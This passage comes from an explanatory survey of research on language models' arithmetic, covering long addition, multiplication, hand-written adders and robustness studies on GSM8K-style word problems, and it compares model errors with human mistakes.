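Many of the failures happened because the model ran out of tokens. Each of these models could use up to 32,768 tokens for its working and answer, and nine of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 failures reached that limit. So did most failures of the open-weight models other than Gemma 4 31B. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished every sum well within the limit. Their seven wrong answers had the same form as the right ones, with between 1 and 637 wrong digits each. Omitting a single digit could put hundreds of others in the wrong place, so even the worst of these answers may have come from one mistake.

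A 1,000-digit sum contains about 190 close carries, so to get 95% of such sums right, a model can make a mistake at no more than about one close carry in 3,700. GPT-6.1 Sol got 19 out of 20 right, which suggests an error rate of about that order, but 20 sums are too few to measure it well. A model with a true accuracy of 86% would still get all 20 right in about one test out of 20. Mohsenvand ran each problem only once per model and also warns that differences of a few problems may be due to chance.

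Mohsenvand accessed the three leading models through their developers' APIs and does not state whether they had tools. The models probably did not use code for the addition, because one line of Python adds 1,000-digit numbers exactly, and a model with Python would be unlikely to use up 32,768 tokens. Mohsenvand also had an interest in the outcome, since the comparison included his own system, which solved all 220 problems. However, he fixed the problems and the scoring rule in advance, which left him less room to make choices that favoured his system.

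The two sets of tests differed too much to establish a trend from GPT-5 to GPT-6.1 Sol. Bie and colleagues told the models to write just the answer. Mohsenvand asked for the exact integer in a box and set the models to a high level of reasoning, which invited a long chain of thought. The lengths of the numbers and the grading also differed. Better models and more written working may both have contributed to the higher scores, but we can't tell from these results how much each did.

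### Checking every column

Mohsenvand's system, also called Sketchpad, is meant to rule out silent mistakes. It uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that can read images. Ordinary software lays out the two numbers on a sheet, one above the other, and shows the model one column at a time, with the carry, the top digit and the bottom digit. The model gives the column's total in one forward pass, and the software writes down the result and moves to the next column. The model's input doesn't include its earlier steps.

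The carry is either blank or 1, and each of the other two cells is blank or holds one of ten digits, so there are 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible views. If the model answers all of them correctly, it adds numbers of any length correctly, because a correct answer on a correct sheet always produces another correct sheet, and the next column is again one of the 242 views. If the model answers incorrectly on any view that can occur in a real sum, it will get at least one sum wrong.

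The system can also subtract, multiply and divide, and all its operations need 2,446 views. The model passed 12 of them before training and all of them after, and a laptop can repeat the check in three and a half minutes. Scores on the laptop differ slightly from those on a server, so Mohsenvand also measured the gap between each correct answer's score and the next highest. Even the smallest gap was large enough that differences well beyond those he observed would not change the answer.

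The guarantee covers the model's part of the work. The software does much of the rest by keeping the columns aligned and visiting them from right to left, so the model cannot misalign the numbers and does not have to predict a carry. Because of the sheet, a model that has learned to add one column can add long numbers. This system is much like the classical computer that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, which can use more tape without any change to its program.

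A chain of thought does not allow the same check, because each step can depend on the steps before it. The number of possible contexts is unlimited, and Mohsenvand proved that no finite set of tests can cover them. For any such set, he constructed a model that passes every relevant test but fails on a longer run. The model's lookup table gives the right answer a fixed lead over the wrong one, while an attention head adds support for the wrong answer that grows as the record of past steps gets longer.

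Suppose the longest test has 100 tokens. With the constants Mohsenvand chose, support for the wrong answer is only about half the lead at that length, so the model passes. At about 310 tokens, the support exceeds the lead and the model makes a mistake. A test of that length would reveal the mistake, but some other model with different constants would pass it and fail on a longer one.

The proof concerns what tests can establish and does not imply that GPT-6.1 Sol contains such a head. Mohsenvand also proved that earlier steps do no harm if they never change any score by more than a certain amount. Correct answers to a finite number of sums can provide evidence that a model meets this condition but cannot prove it, just as they can only provide evidence about a human clerk.

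### Addition written into the weights

The failures of trained models leave open whether a transformer can do long addition without a worksheet. To find out, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, had Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI agent, write adders into two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The agent added neurons and attention heads to the existing layers and worked out their weights without training on example sums. It could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits, and for longer numbers it could request only the overall accuracy at each length.

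Ten sessions produced ten adders, and each got every sum right in a hidden test of 100 problems at each length from 1 to 30 digits, answering with only the final number. Without an adder, the larger model got at most 2% right at each length from 17 digits up. In a small trial with a chain of thought, it solved 15% of 15-digit sums and no 20-digit sums. Rivadeneira Quintero also trained it on 25,600 practice sums with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a model. It then got 91.5% right at up to 12 digits, 13.0% at 13 to 20 digits and none at 21 to 30.

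One of the adders has 330 neurons and 90 attention heads in six layers. It first measures how long the numbers are and uses this to find the two digits, a and b, that belong in the column it is about to write. It then checks several columns to the right. A column whose digits add up to 10 or more generates a carry, and a column whose digits add up to 9 passes on any carry it receives. The adder uses these sums to work out the incoming carry c, then writes the last digit of a + b + c.

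The adders can look ahead only a limited number of columns. According to the agent's own reports, they can fail when five to eight columns in a row each add up to 9, depending on the adder. Only about one in 4,000 random 30-digit sums contains five such columns in a row, so tests with random numbers will seldom reveal the problem. The sum 4,444,445 + 5,555,555 has six in a row and could make some of the adders fail.

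The result is strong evidence that the fixed number of layers does not stop these models from adding 30-digit numbers. Bie and colleagues reach a similar view from theory, placing basic arithmetic among the tasks that modern architectures can solve exactly. The evidence about training is weaker. LoRA failed with this material and budget, but Rivadeneira Quintero accepts that better methods for length generalisation exist. The written adders also have some advantages, since they do part of their calculation at higher numerical precision.

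They are also brittle in that they respond only to the form of question the agent built them for. A sum inside a story would not activate them. Even a perfect calculator for addition and subtraction raised the larger model's score on one set of word problems only from 23.5% to 28.25%, so arithmetic was not its main difficulty there.

### How people get sums wrong

Children's mistakes in column arithmetic can be more systematic than the models' mistakes. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978), John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed that many wrong answers come from consistently following a procedure with faults, which they called bugs. In one example, a pupil never clears the carry. To add 328 and 917, he works out 8 + 7 = 15, writes 5 and carries 1. He correctly adds the 1 in the tens column, but then adds it again in the hundreds column and gets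 1,345 instead of 1,245. He still gets 41 + 9 right, because there is no hundreds column.

Kurt VanLehn, who developed this work in *Mind Bugs* (1990), explained many bugs as improvised repairs. A pupil who reaches a step she has forgotten or never learned does something plausible to get past it. Bugs can change from one test to the next, but while a pupil has one, a teacher can often predict her exact wrong answer.

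A close carry error is harder to predict. The model gets most columns of that kind right and some wrong, apparently at random, which is more like a slip by someone who knows the procedure than a pupil's bug. GPT-5's trouble with short tokens is closer to a bug because it depends on a fixed feature of the problem. But that feature makes mistakes more likely, not certain, and no known bug in children depends on whether the number of digits is a multiple of three.

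Many adults who know how to add can also make the same mistake. Giannouli (2013), in *Number perseveration in healthy subjects*, showed 300 university students the numbers 1,000, 40, 1,000, 30, 1,000, 20, 1,000 and 10, one at a time. The students added them in their heads and wrote down only the final total. 70 students (23%) gave the correct answer, 4,100, and 184 (61%) answered 5,000.

The running total before the last step is 4,090, and adding 10 produces a carry into the hundreds. Most students put it in the thousands instead. Giannouli attributes this to the thousands having changed so often that the students continued the pattern. Extra time made no detectable difference. With the numbers in black, 28% were right when each number appeared for 2 seconds and 33% when it appeared for 15. Memory span scores did not predict success either, though science students did better than humanities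 students.

Nearly two-thirds of these students gave the same wrong answer, though none had a known calculation disorder, so mistakes that recur on the same problem are weak evidence that someone lacks the rule. The students also worked under harder conditions than a model that can write out its working, because they had no paper and each number disappeared before the next one came. Most could presumably have added the same eight numbers in a written column, but Giannouli did not test this.

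## Multiplying numbers of several digits

To multiply two four-digit numbers on paper, a person looks up 16 products of single digits in a memorised table and adds them in the right columns. Each step is easy, but there are many more steps than in adding two numbers of the same length. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues used multiplication, logic puzzles and a standard programming exercise to study why language models failed at problems with many steps.

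They drew each problem as a computation graph, a diagram with a node for every number in the calculation and arrows from each number to the numbers computed from it. The graph for 37 × 48 starts with the four digits, continues through products such as 7 × 8 = 56 and then column totals and carries, and ends with 1776. Longer numbers make the graph wider, because there are more products, and deeper, because there are more carries in a row.

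GPT-4's accuracy fell steeply as the graphs grew. According to Dziri's summary for the research institute Ai2, *Faith and fate* (2023), the model multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and four-digit numbers 4% of the time. Including examples with written steps in the prompt raised its accuracy on three-digit numbers to 92%, but accuracy on the hardest problems stayed near zero.

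To check whether GPT-4 had seen too few long multiplications, the team trained an earlier model, GPT-3, on about 1.8 million more multiplication problems. They trained one version on answers alone and another on answers with written steps. Both did well on new problems of the sizes used in training and failed on larger ones. The team also continued training long after accuracy had levelled off, because some networks suddenly begin to generalise at that stage, but these did not.

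Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match fragments of calculations they have seen before. Parts of a test problem's graph appeared more often in the training data when the model solved the problem correctly. Wrong answers also tended to have the right first and last digits, which depend on only a small part of the graph. The last digit of 37 × 48 must be 6 because 7 × 8 ends in 6, and the leading digits of the two numbers usually determine the first digit of the product.

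The counts are weaker evidence than the failure on larger problems. A pupil who follows the rule for long multiplication also makes fewer mistakes on products she has practised often, so success on familiar parts doesn't show that the rule is missing. The pattern of right and wrong digits is more informative.

### Why the middle digits are hard

Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, so that 37 has a₀ = 7 and a₁ = 3, and 48 has b₀ = 8 and b₁ = 4. For column k of the answer, let s_k be the sum of all products a_i × b_j with i + j = k. The digit c_k and the carry r_k are then

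c_k = (s_k + r_{k−1}) mod 10

r_k = ⌊(s_k + r_{k−1}) / 10⌋

where "mod 10" keeps the last digit, the brackets ⌊ ⌋ drop the fraction, and the first column has no incoming carry.

| Column k | Products, s_k | Carry in | Total | Digit, c_k | Carry out, r_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 × 8 = 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 × 8 + 7 × 4 = 52 | 5 | 57 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 5 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

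The digits read from bottom to top are 1776. Column 2 has only one product, which alone would give the digit 2. The 5 carried from column 1 makes it 7, and that carry depends on all three other products.

In a product of two four-digit numbers, column 3 adds four products to a carry that depends on six more. Columns further left depend on even more products. A rough estimate usually gives the leftmost digit, but not the middle digits, which need a longer calculation. The carries are also larger than in addition. Adding two numbers never produces a carry above 1, but column 3 of 9,999 × 9,999 carries 35.

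### Implicit chain of thought

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained the same small transformer in two ways on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. The model had two layers with four attention heads each. They wrote all numbers with the units digit first.

With ordinary training on problems and answers, the network got only about 1% of the products right. It got about 81% of the individual digits right, so an average answer had one or two wrong digits out of eight. Accuracy stopped improving after 13 passes through the data, though training continued to 60.

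The other method was implicit chain of thought, which Yuntian Deng and colleagues had introduced in 2023. The first training examples contain written steps. For 12 × 34, these are 48 (12 × 4), 360 (12 × 30) and the running total, 408. After each pass through the data, software deletes a few more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer remain. The network then has to do the missing steps internally. At the end of training, it solved all 1,000 test problems without writing any working.

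To see how the two networks differed, Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a problem at a time and measured the effect on the scores for each digit of the answer. In the successful network, the middle digits of the answer responded to all the digits they should depend on. In the other network, they did not respond to some of them. The team could also estimate the running total s_k + r_{k−1} much more accurately from the successful network's activity than from the other network's.

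The successful network's attention forms what the team calls a tree. Each head in the first layer attends to one digit from each factor and stores information about their product at the current position in the text. When the network writes a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer collect the products it needs from those positions. For c₂, the position of b₂ supplies a₁ × b₁ and a₀ × b₂, while the position of b₀ supplies a₂ × b₀. The position of c₀ supplies two products that affect the carry. The network can combine many products with only two layers because it has already stored information about them at earlier tokens.

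It also represents digits with periodic curves, much like those in GPT-J's helix. The network trained in the ordinary way showed no obvious pattern of this kind.

### A failure of training

During ordinary training, the network quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost digit, and then c₂, but it never learned c₃ to c₆. Other transformers also learn the digits of a product at different times. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), a model trained to multiply five-digit numbers by a single digit learned the answer's digits partly independently of one another, and the steps of the task one after another.

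Training changes a network's weights in small steps that reduce its errors. Bai and colleagues conclude that this network reached a local optimum, a point where no small change helps even though a much better set of weights exists. The formula offers a possible reason. If a network can compute every contribution to the total of 57 in column 1 of 37 × 48 except 7 × 4 = 28, it gets 29, which ends in 9 instead of 7. Without the missing product, the others give almost no information about the last digit of the total, so learning one more product may not reduce the network's errors until it has learned them all.

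Ordinary training also failed with a larger network of 12 layers and eight heads, which got about 1% of products right and had trouble with the same digits. This is not good evidence about much larger models. Bai and colleagues cite another team's model with two billion parameters (adjustable weights) that got 95% right. That is far higher than 1%, though they treat it as a sign that scale does not solve the problem.

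They then tested their explanation by giving the small network a second training target. They attached a simple readout to two heads in the second layer and trained it to predict the running total at each digit. Training now minimised

L = L_LM + λ L_aux

where L_LM measures the errors in the answer's tokens, L_aux measures the squared error of the predicted totals, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The trained network got 99% of products right without ever seeing written steps.

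Unlike the last digit alone, the new target rewards partial progress. If the network misses the 28 in column 1, its estimate of the total is 28 too low, and learning that product reduces the error even if other products are still missing.

Two layers are therefore enough to represent multiplication of four-digit numbers, but ordinary training did not produce the right weights. Rivadeneira Quintero's hand-written adders led to a similar conclusion about long sums, and *Faith and Fate* also accepts that transformers can express the tasks it covers. The result does not extend to arbitrarily long numbers, because a fixed number of layers limits how many steps a network can do in one pass. The remedy also works only if someone already knows the method and can supply the running totals.

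### Whether the layout causes the difficulty

Each step of long multiplication on paper involves only a few digits, so a person never has to combine ten products at once, and the columns keep the relevant digits close together. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the long distances between digits come from writing the problem in a line and giving it to an unsuitable network, not from multiplication itself.

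Wei supports this with a method for binary numbers, whose digits are all 0 or 1. The cell in row i and column j of a grid starts with the value a_i × b_j. At each step, the values move one cell diagonally towards the first column, where values that belong in the same place of the answer are added together. Each cell in that column keeps the remainder after division by 2 and carries the quotient to the next cell. Eventually the first column contains the product. Each cell's update requires only information from a three-by-three block of cells.

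A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of two to six binary digits. Wei then ran it repeatedly on every cell of larger grids. It made no mistakes in 50 tests at each of several lengths, up to 4,096 binary digits (about 1,230 decimal digits).

This is impressive, but the network had a lot of help. The grid already contained every product, so the network did not have to find out which digits to multiply, a large part of what the attention tree does. It also learned from correct examples of single steps rather than from problems and answers. Information still has to travel a long way, but now it does so over many steps, up to 4,106 for the longest problems, which is far more than the number of layers in a transformer.

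Wei also gave small transformers the same grids and training. They learned the single steps perfectly but failed on grids larger than those in training, so a better layout is not enough by itself. Wei agrees that the layout has to suit the network, and his experiments support that more modest claim. A model that reads digits in a line and must answer in one pass per token does have to handle the long-range dependency.

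Putting spaces between digits, a much simpler change of layout, did help an ordinary transformer. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer model on a million products of four-digit numbers, with extra examples that contained many carries. The model wrote its answers from left to right without intermediate steps. It got 1% right without the spaces, while models from three training runs with spaces got 89%, 80% and 78% right.

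Without spaces, the model's activity at each digit of the answer must both represent that digit and predict the next. A space has no numerical value, so the model can use its position to work out the following digit. To test this, Satariyan and colleagues copied the activity at the space before the thousands digit from one problem into another with a different carry. When they did this after the fifth of the six layers, the digit changed to match the inserted carry in 84% of cases. The two problems had the same sum of products in that column, so the activity might represent the column's total rather than the carry alone.

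Even with spaces, the model learned the middle digits last, and most of its remaining mistakes were middle digits off by one. The spaces may have helped by giving each digit its own position or by giving the model more passes to compute. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and the result without spaces comes from a single run.

A more drastic change is to put the whole number in one token. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) encoded each number in a binary format that computers use for decimals. They trained a model with 117 million parameters on arithmetic, sorting and ordinary text. It gave the exact answer to 97.8% of multiplications of numbers with up to 15 significant digits, without writing out intermediate steps. The same kind of model got 78.4% right with one token per digit and 29.0%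 with a standard tokenizer.

The order of training also mattered. The team started with easy problems and introduced harder ones as the model improved. Without this, the new encoding lost most of its advantage, and the average share of leading digits the model got right in multiplication fell from 99% to 39%. The 1% result in the experiment by Bai and colleagues is therefore not a general limit on answering without writing out the steps. But even with a good encoding, a network that can represent a calculation may still need help to learn it.

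### Minimal and maximal reasoning

Written steps help only if each step is small enough for the model. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a small model worked out 983 × 43 by splitting it into six simpler products. It got all six right and wrote

36000 + 2700 + 3200 + 240 + 120 + 9 = 43992

The correct total is 42,269. The model could do the multiplication but not the addition that followed. The format required it to add as many as nine numbers in one step, with no running total, and it scored 0.0% on complete multi-digit problems.

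Kreitner and colleagues also tested eight leading models of 2025 on 500 multiplications, again with up to 15 significant digits and some with decimals. They ran several of them with as little reasoning as possible and then with as much as possible. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the true product to 15 significant digits.

| Model | Correct, minimal or no reasoning | Average tokens | Correct, maximal reasoning | Average tokens |
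|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 21 | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 22 | 64.2% | 5,789 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% | 12 | 63.6% | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 101 | 42.2% | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 22 | 27.8% | 13,698 |

The instructions banned calculators and code. Kreitner and colleagues could not check whether the commercial models obeyed, so they treat those scores as upper limits. The models did make mistakes, and their visible reasoning looked like calculation by hand.

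GPT-5 did worse than most of the other models with minimal reasoning but better than all of them with maximal reasoning. This is hard to explain if it does not know how to multiply. Fodor and Pylyshyn would attribute such a difference in people to a lack of time or paper. GPT-5 may have learned to multiply only in writing, but most people can also multiply 15-digit numbers only in writing.

Even without much reasoning, its answers were usually not random. Judging by the average share of leading digits it got right, roughly the first three digits of its wrong answers were correct. This fits Dziri and colleagues' finding that the start of a product is much easier than the middle.

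Accuracy depended on how a model used its tokens as well as how many it used. Gemini 2.5 Flash used over 13,000 tokens per problem and solved fewer than a third correctly, while gpt-oss-120b, a model that always reasons, solved 87.2% correctly with about 1,800.

The results also count against Dziri's 2023 prediction that step-by-step solutions could not overcome the difficulty because models predict one token at a time. In support, the team proved that, under certain assumptions, the chance of a wrong answer approaches 1 as problems grow. Like the formula for long sums, this proof does not show how long a problem must be before failure becomes likely. GPT-4 with examples in its prompt failed at four-digit numbers, whereas GPT-5, which also predicts one token at a time, solved almost all of a much harder set.

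By late 2026, the best reasoning models no longer had trouble with multiplication of this kind. In Mohsenvand's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got all 120 products right. A model with a true error rate of 2.5% would do this only about one time in 20, so their error rates on such problems are probably lower. All three used a high level of reasoning, so the tests do not show whether newer models have also become better at multiplying without it.

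### How well adults multiply

Dziri et al. contrasted GPT-4's 59% accuracy in multiplying three-digit numbers with people's ability to solve such problems once they have learned the basic rules. This compares what people are able to do with how the model actually scored. People's actual scores on written multiplication are much lower than one might expect.

Ganor-Stern (2018), in *Do Exact Calculation and Computation Estimation Reflect the Same Skills?*, gave 25 college students in Israel 20 products of two-digit numbers, such as 43 × 76. The students could work out each problem on paper, without a calculator or a time limit. On average, they got 62% right and took about 18 seconds per problem.

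| Group | Number of people | Correct | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth grade | 33 | 36% | 89 seconds |
| Fifth grade | 33 | 62% | 90 seconds |
| Sixth grade | 33 | 69% | 89 seconds |
| College students | 25 | 62% | 18 seconds |

The students were no more accurate than children half their age, though they were five times as fast. Ganor-Stern suggests that adults lose the skill because they use calculators. Haste could be another reason, since the students were free to take longer and had little to gain from a correct answer. Their accuracy also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points, so some students were nearly perfect and others got most problems wrong.

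These were only a few students at one college, so their score does not show how well adults can multiply at best. It does show that a low score on long multiplication is weak evidence that a model reasons differently from people. The students had paper, and each of their problems required only four single-digit products. GPT-4 scored 59% without written steps on problems that required nine.

In a second task, participants judged whether a product was larger or smaller than a given number. Accuracy was about 80%, and fourth graders did as well as college students. Across all participants, skill at exact calculation was only weakly related to skill at estimation (a correlation of 0.35). People's sense of a product's size may therefore be partly separate from their ability to calculate it, much as a model can get the first digits right and the middle ones wrong.

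## Familiar problems with altered details

A word problem, unlike the sums and products discussed so far, requires the solver to first work out from a story what to calculate. GSM8K, a 2021 collection of almost 8,800 school math problems, became a standard test of this ability. The problems need only the four basic operations, and by 2024 the best models solved about 95% of them.

The problems and their solutions are public, so a model may have been trained on them and may partly be reproducing them. Researchers can check this by changing details that don't affect the method. Someone who can solve a problem about 44 kiwis should also be able to solve it with 52 kiwis, or with apples.

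Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the test problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with blanks. Each blank has a list or range of permitted values, and further conditions keep the problem sensible, for example by requiring a division to give a whole number. They filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 sets of 100 problems. They checked ten versions of each template by hand and looked again at any problem that fewer than two models had solved.

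They also changed the templates themselves, adding either clauses that require more calculation or a clause that does not affect the answer. They gave each of 25 models eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step solutions. Newer models have since replaced all 25, so the scores below are of historical interest. The o1 models were OpenAI's first reasoning models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
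|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

### New names and numbers

Every set of 100 problems required the same reasoning, but scores varied from set to set. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Most models did better on the original problems than on the typical altered set. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the originals were in the training data, and that the models match new problems to familiar ones instead of reasoning formally.

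The variation is weak evidence for this. Gemma2-9B's average score was 79%. If it had a 79% chance of solving each problem, chance alone would give its scores on sets of 100 problems a standard deviation of about 4 points. The actual standard deviation was 3, so the spread shows only that the model solved some problems unreliably.

In reply to such criticism, Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that an ideal reasoner that understands a problem should solve every version in which only the names differ. Gemma2-9B failed some renamed versions of problems it had solved. But occasional slips would also cause such failures, and people would not meet this standard perfectly either.

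The drop from the original problems to the altered ones is more interesting, because slips should be equally common in both. But there are only 100 originals, so a model that solves 81% of such problems in the long run will get at least 85 right about one time in six. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treated the score on the originals as exact. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues objected to this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

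### A re-evaluation with 20 models

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analysed the answers with a mixed model, a statistical method for grouped data. The answers here are grouped by template. If a language model cannot solve the problem about kiwis, it may fail all 50 versions, and those failures are not independent pieces of evidence. The mixed model therefore estimates how hard each template is and tests whether the altered versions are harder than the original from the same template.

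Let p be the probability of a correct answer. The analysis assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + u + v × x

where b is the language model's general level, u is the adjustment for the template, and x is 0 for an original problem and 1 for an altered one. The number of interest is v. If it is zero, alteration makes no difference, and if it is negative, alteration makes the problem harder. To find out how far v might be off, the team repeated the analysis 2,000 times for each language model, each time with a new random selection of templates.

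Eight of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop, meaning there would be less than a 1 in 20 chance of so large a change if altering the problems made no difference. But with 20 models, about one such result is expected by chance. After a standard correction for this, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant. Its odds of a correct answer fell to 0.23 times their original value, so its chance of solving a problem it would otherwise solve 80% of the time would fall to about 48%.

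The drops that were not statistically significant may still be real. Some were about 7 points, and with 100 original problems, the test could easily miss a real change of that size. Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the altered problems, but these results are not independent. All the models were given the same problems, so if the altered versions are slightly harder for some ordinary reason, nearly every model will do worse.

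Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in both versions of the problems and found that the altered problems tend to have larger ones. The share of numbers below a given size is up to 12 percentage points lower in the altered problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues had noticed more three-digit answers but thought the models could handle them. This was too optimistic for weaker models, which make more mistakes with large numbers. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight models.

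They also asked these eight models to write a short Python program for each problem, and ran the programs. Phi-2 then solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the altered problems, so it apparently sets up both about equally well and goes wrong in the arithmetic. However, number size alone did not explain its drop with every kind of prompt. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B seem more likely to rely on learned patterns. Their drops had little or nothing to do with large numbers and disappeared when the team changed the style of the worked examples.

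The style of the examples could matter more than the names and numbers in the problems. Llama-3-8B solved 55% of the original problems with the usual examples but only 21% when the examples explained the same solutions in other words. Many of its replies were empty. This drop shows brittleness, but it has little to do with whether the model had memorised the problems.

The re-evaluation also casts doubt on one of the most striking drops in the 2024 results. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that Gemma-7B fell from 50.0% on the original problems to 25.6% on the altered ones. They gave the same 25.6% for another version of the model, which had scored 33.0% on the originals. On the altered problems, Długosz and colleagues measured 47.7% for Gemma-7B and 22.8% for the other version. The 25.6% reported for Gemma-7B may therefore have been a copying mistake, although differences in software or model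 version could also explain the gap.

Długosz and colleagues left out OpenAI's models, and the largest model they tested has 27 billion parameters. GPT-4o and o1-mini did not do noticeably worse with new names and numbers even in 2024, so there was little drop to explain for them. The re-evaluation also did not test the added steps or the irrelevant clause, which had produced much larger drops.

### Added steps

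In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. Adding a clause that lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes changes the answer to $24. Adding a second clause, which gives a 25% discount on bills above $10, changes it to $18.

Gemma2-27B's accuracy fell by about 8 points with one more clause and by a further 17 with two. Mirzadeh and colleagues consider this evidence against formal reasoning, because the work grows steadily while accuracy falls faster with each clause. But they accept that the clauses don't each add one step of equal difficulty, which weakens the argument. The discount clause requires the solver to get everything else right, then compare the bill with $10, take a percentage and subtract it.

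Arithmetic errors explain little of the fall in accuracy. In its solutions to the longest problems, a version of Gemma2-9B got 97.1% of the equations right. At that rate, a solution with five equations would contain no arithmetic errors about 86% of the time, but the model solved only 41.8% of the problems, so it must often have chosen the wrong calculation.

Further training Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added clause slightly improved its performance on such problems but worsened it on problems with two added clauses. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that more training data would not improve reasoning. Their scores for o1-preview suggest that another kind of training can, since that model did no worse with two added clauses than with none.

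### Oliver's smaller kiwis

In the best-known problem from this work, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis in total, because their size doesn't affect the count. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

In another problem, Liam buys school supplies, and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. He owes $291 at today's prices, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Mirzadeh and colleagues observed that models tend to turn any statement with a number into an operation, and often treat a "discount" as a multiplication whatever the context.

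Mirzadeh and colleagues expected worked examples to help. One prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause, so a model only had to repeat the method with new numbers. Another contained eight problems with irrelevant clauses and solutions that ignored them. Neither prompt restored the lost accuracy in Llama3-8B or Phi-3, although some weaker models improved a lot with solved versions of the same problem. The researchers took this as a sign of a flaw that prompting could not fix.

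*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more charitable explanation. A reader who assumes that the question contains only useful information might conclude that Oliver doesn't count the five small kiwis, since there would otherwise be no reason to mention them.

The original problems with irrelevant clauses were never released, so the post's experiment used new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 added a clause to each of 1,000 problems, and 945 of the results were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added clause was irrelevant and kept only 117. For example, it kept a clause mentioning that some of the boys in a problem are siblings of some of the girls, but rejected one that gave last month's sale price for the same item.

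With all the clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as models had in 2024. With only the 117 approved clauses, they lost between 0 and 2 points, which could easily be chance. The difference came from the choice of clauses rather than from improvements in newer models, since the drop also disappeared for GPT-4o, which was tested in a version from August 2024.

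The weak point is that a language model, GPT-5.5, chose which clauses to keep. If models tend to mistake irrelevant numbers for relevant ones, GPT-5.5 may do so too and reject exactly the clauses that mislead the others. The remaining problems would then be easy for all of them, and the drop would disappear even if the weakness were real. A second auditor, Claude Opus, kept about 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the two often disagreed. The drop was small with either selection, which is reassuring, but both auditors are language models and could share the same weakness.

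Some rejected clauses do change the problem. For example, if a review finds that three of a player's baskets were worth two points instead of three, his total goes down. The kiwi problem seems different, because the question is how many Oliver has and nothing suggests that he threw the small ones away. So at least some of the failures in 2024 were plain mistakes, but it is hard to say how many without the original problems.

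### Rewording, noise and impossible premises

Testing a model on a single altered version of a problem shows whether it fails, but not how much change it can handle. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered each of the same 100 problems in several ways, with up to five degrees of severity. A language model wrote the alterations, and automatic checks, some of them by language models, removed about a fifth of the candidates, leaving 4,473 problems.

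The table shows accuracy on problems altered in ways that do not change the answer. In every row except the first, problems with a larger share of their text changed get more weight.

| Alteration | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Misspellings and corrupted words | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
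| New layout | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Padding | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

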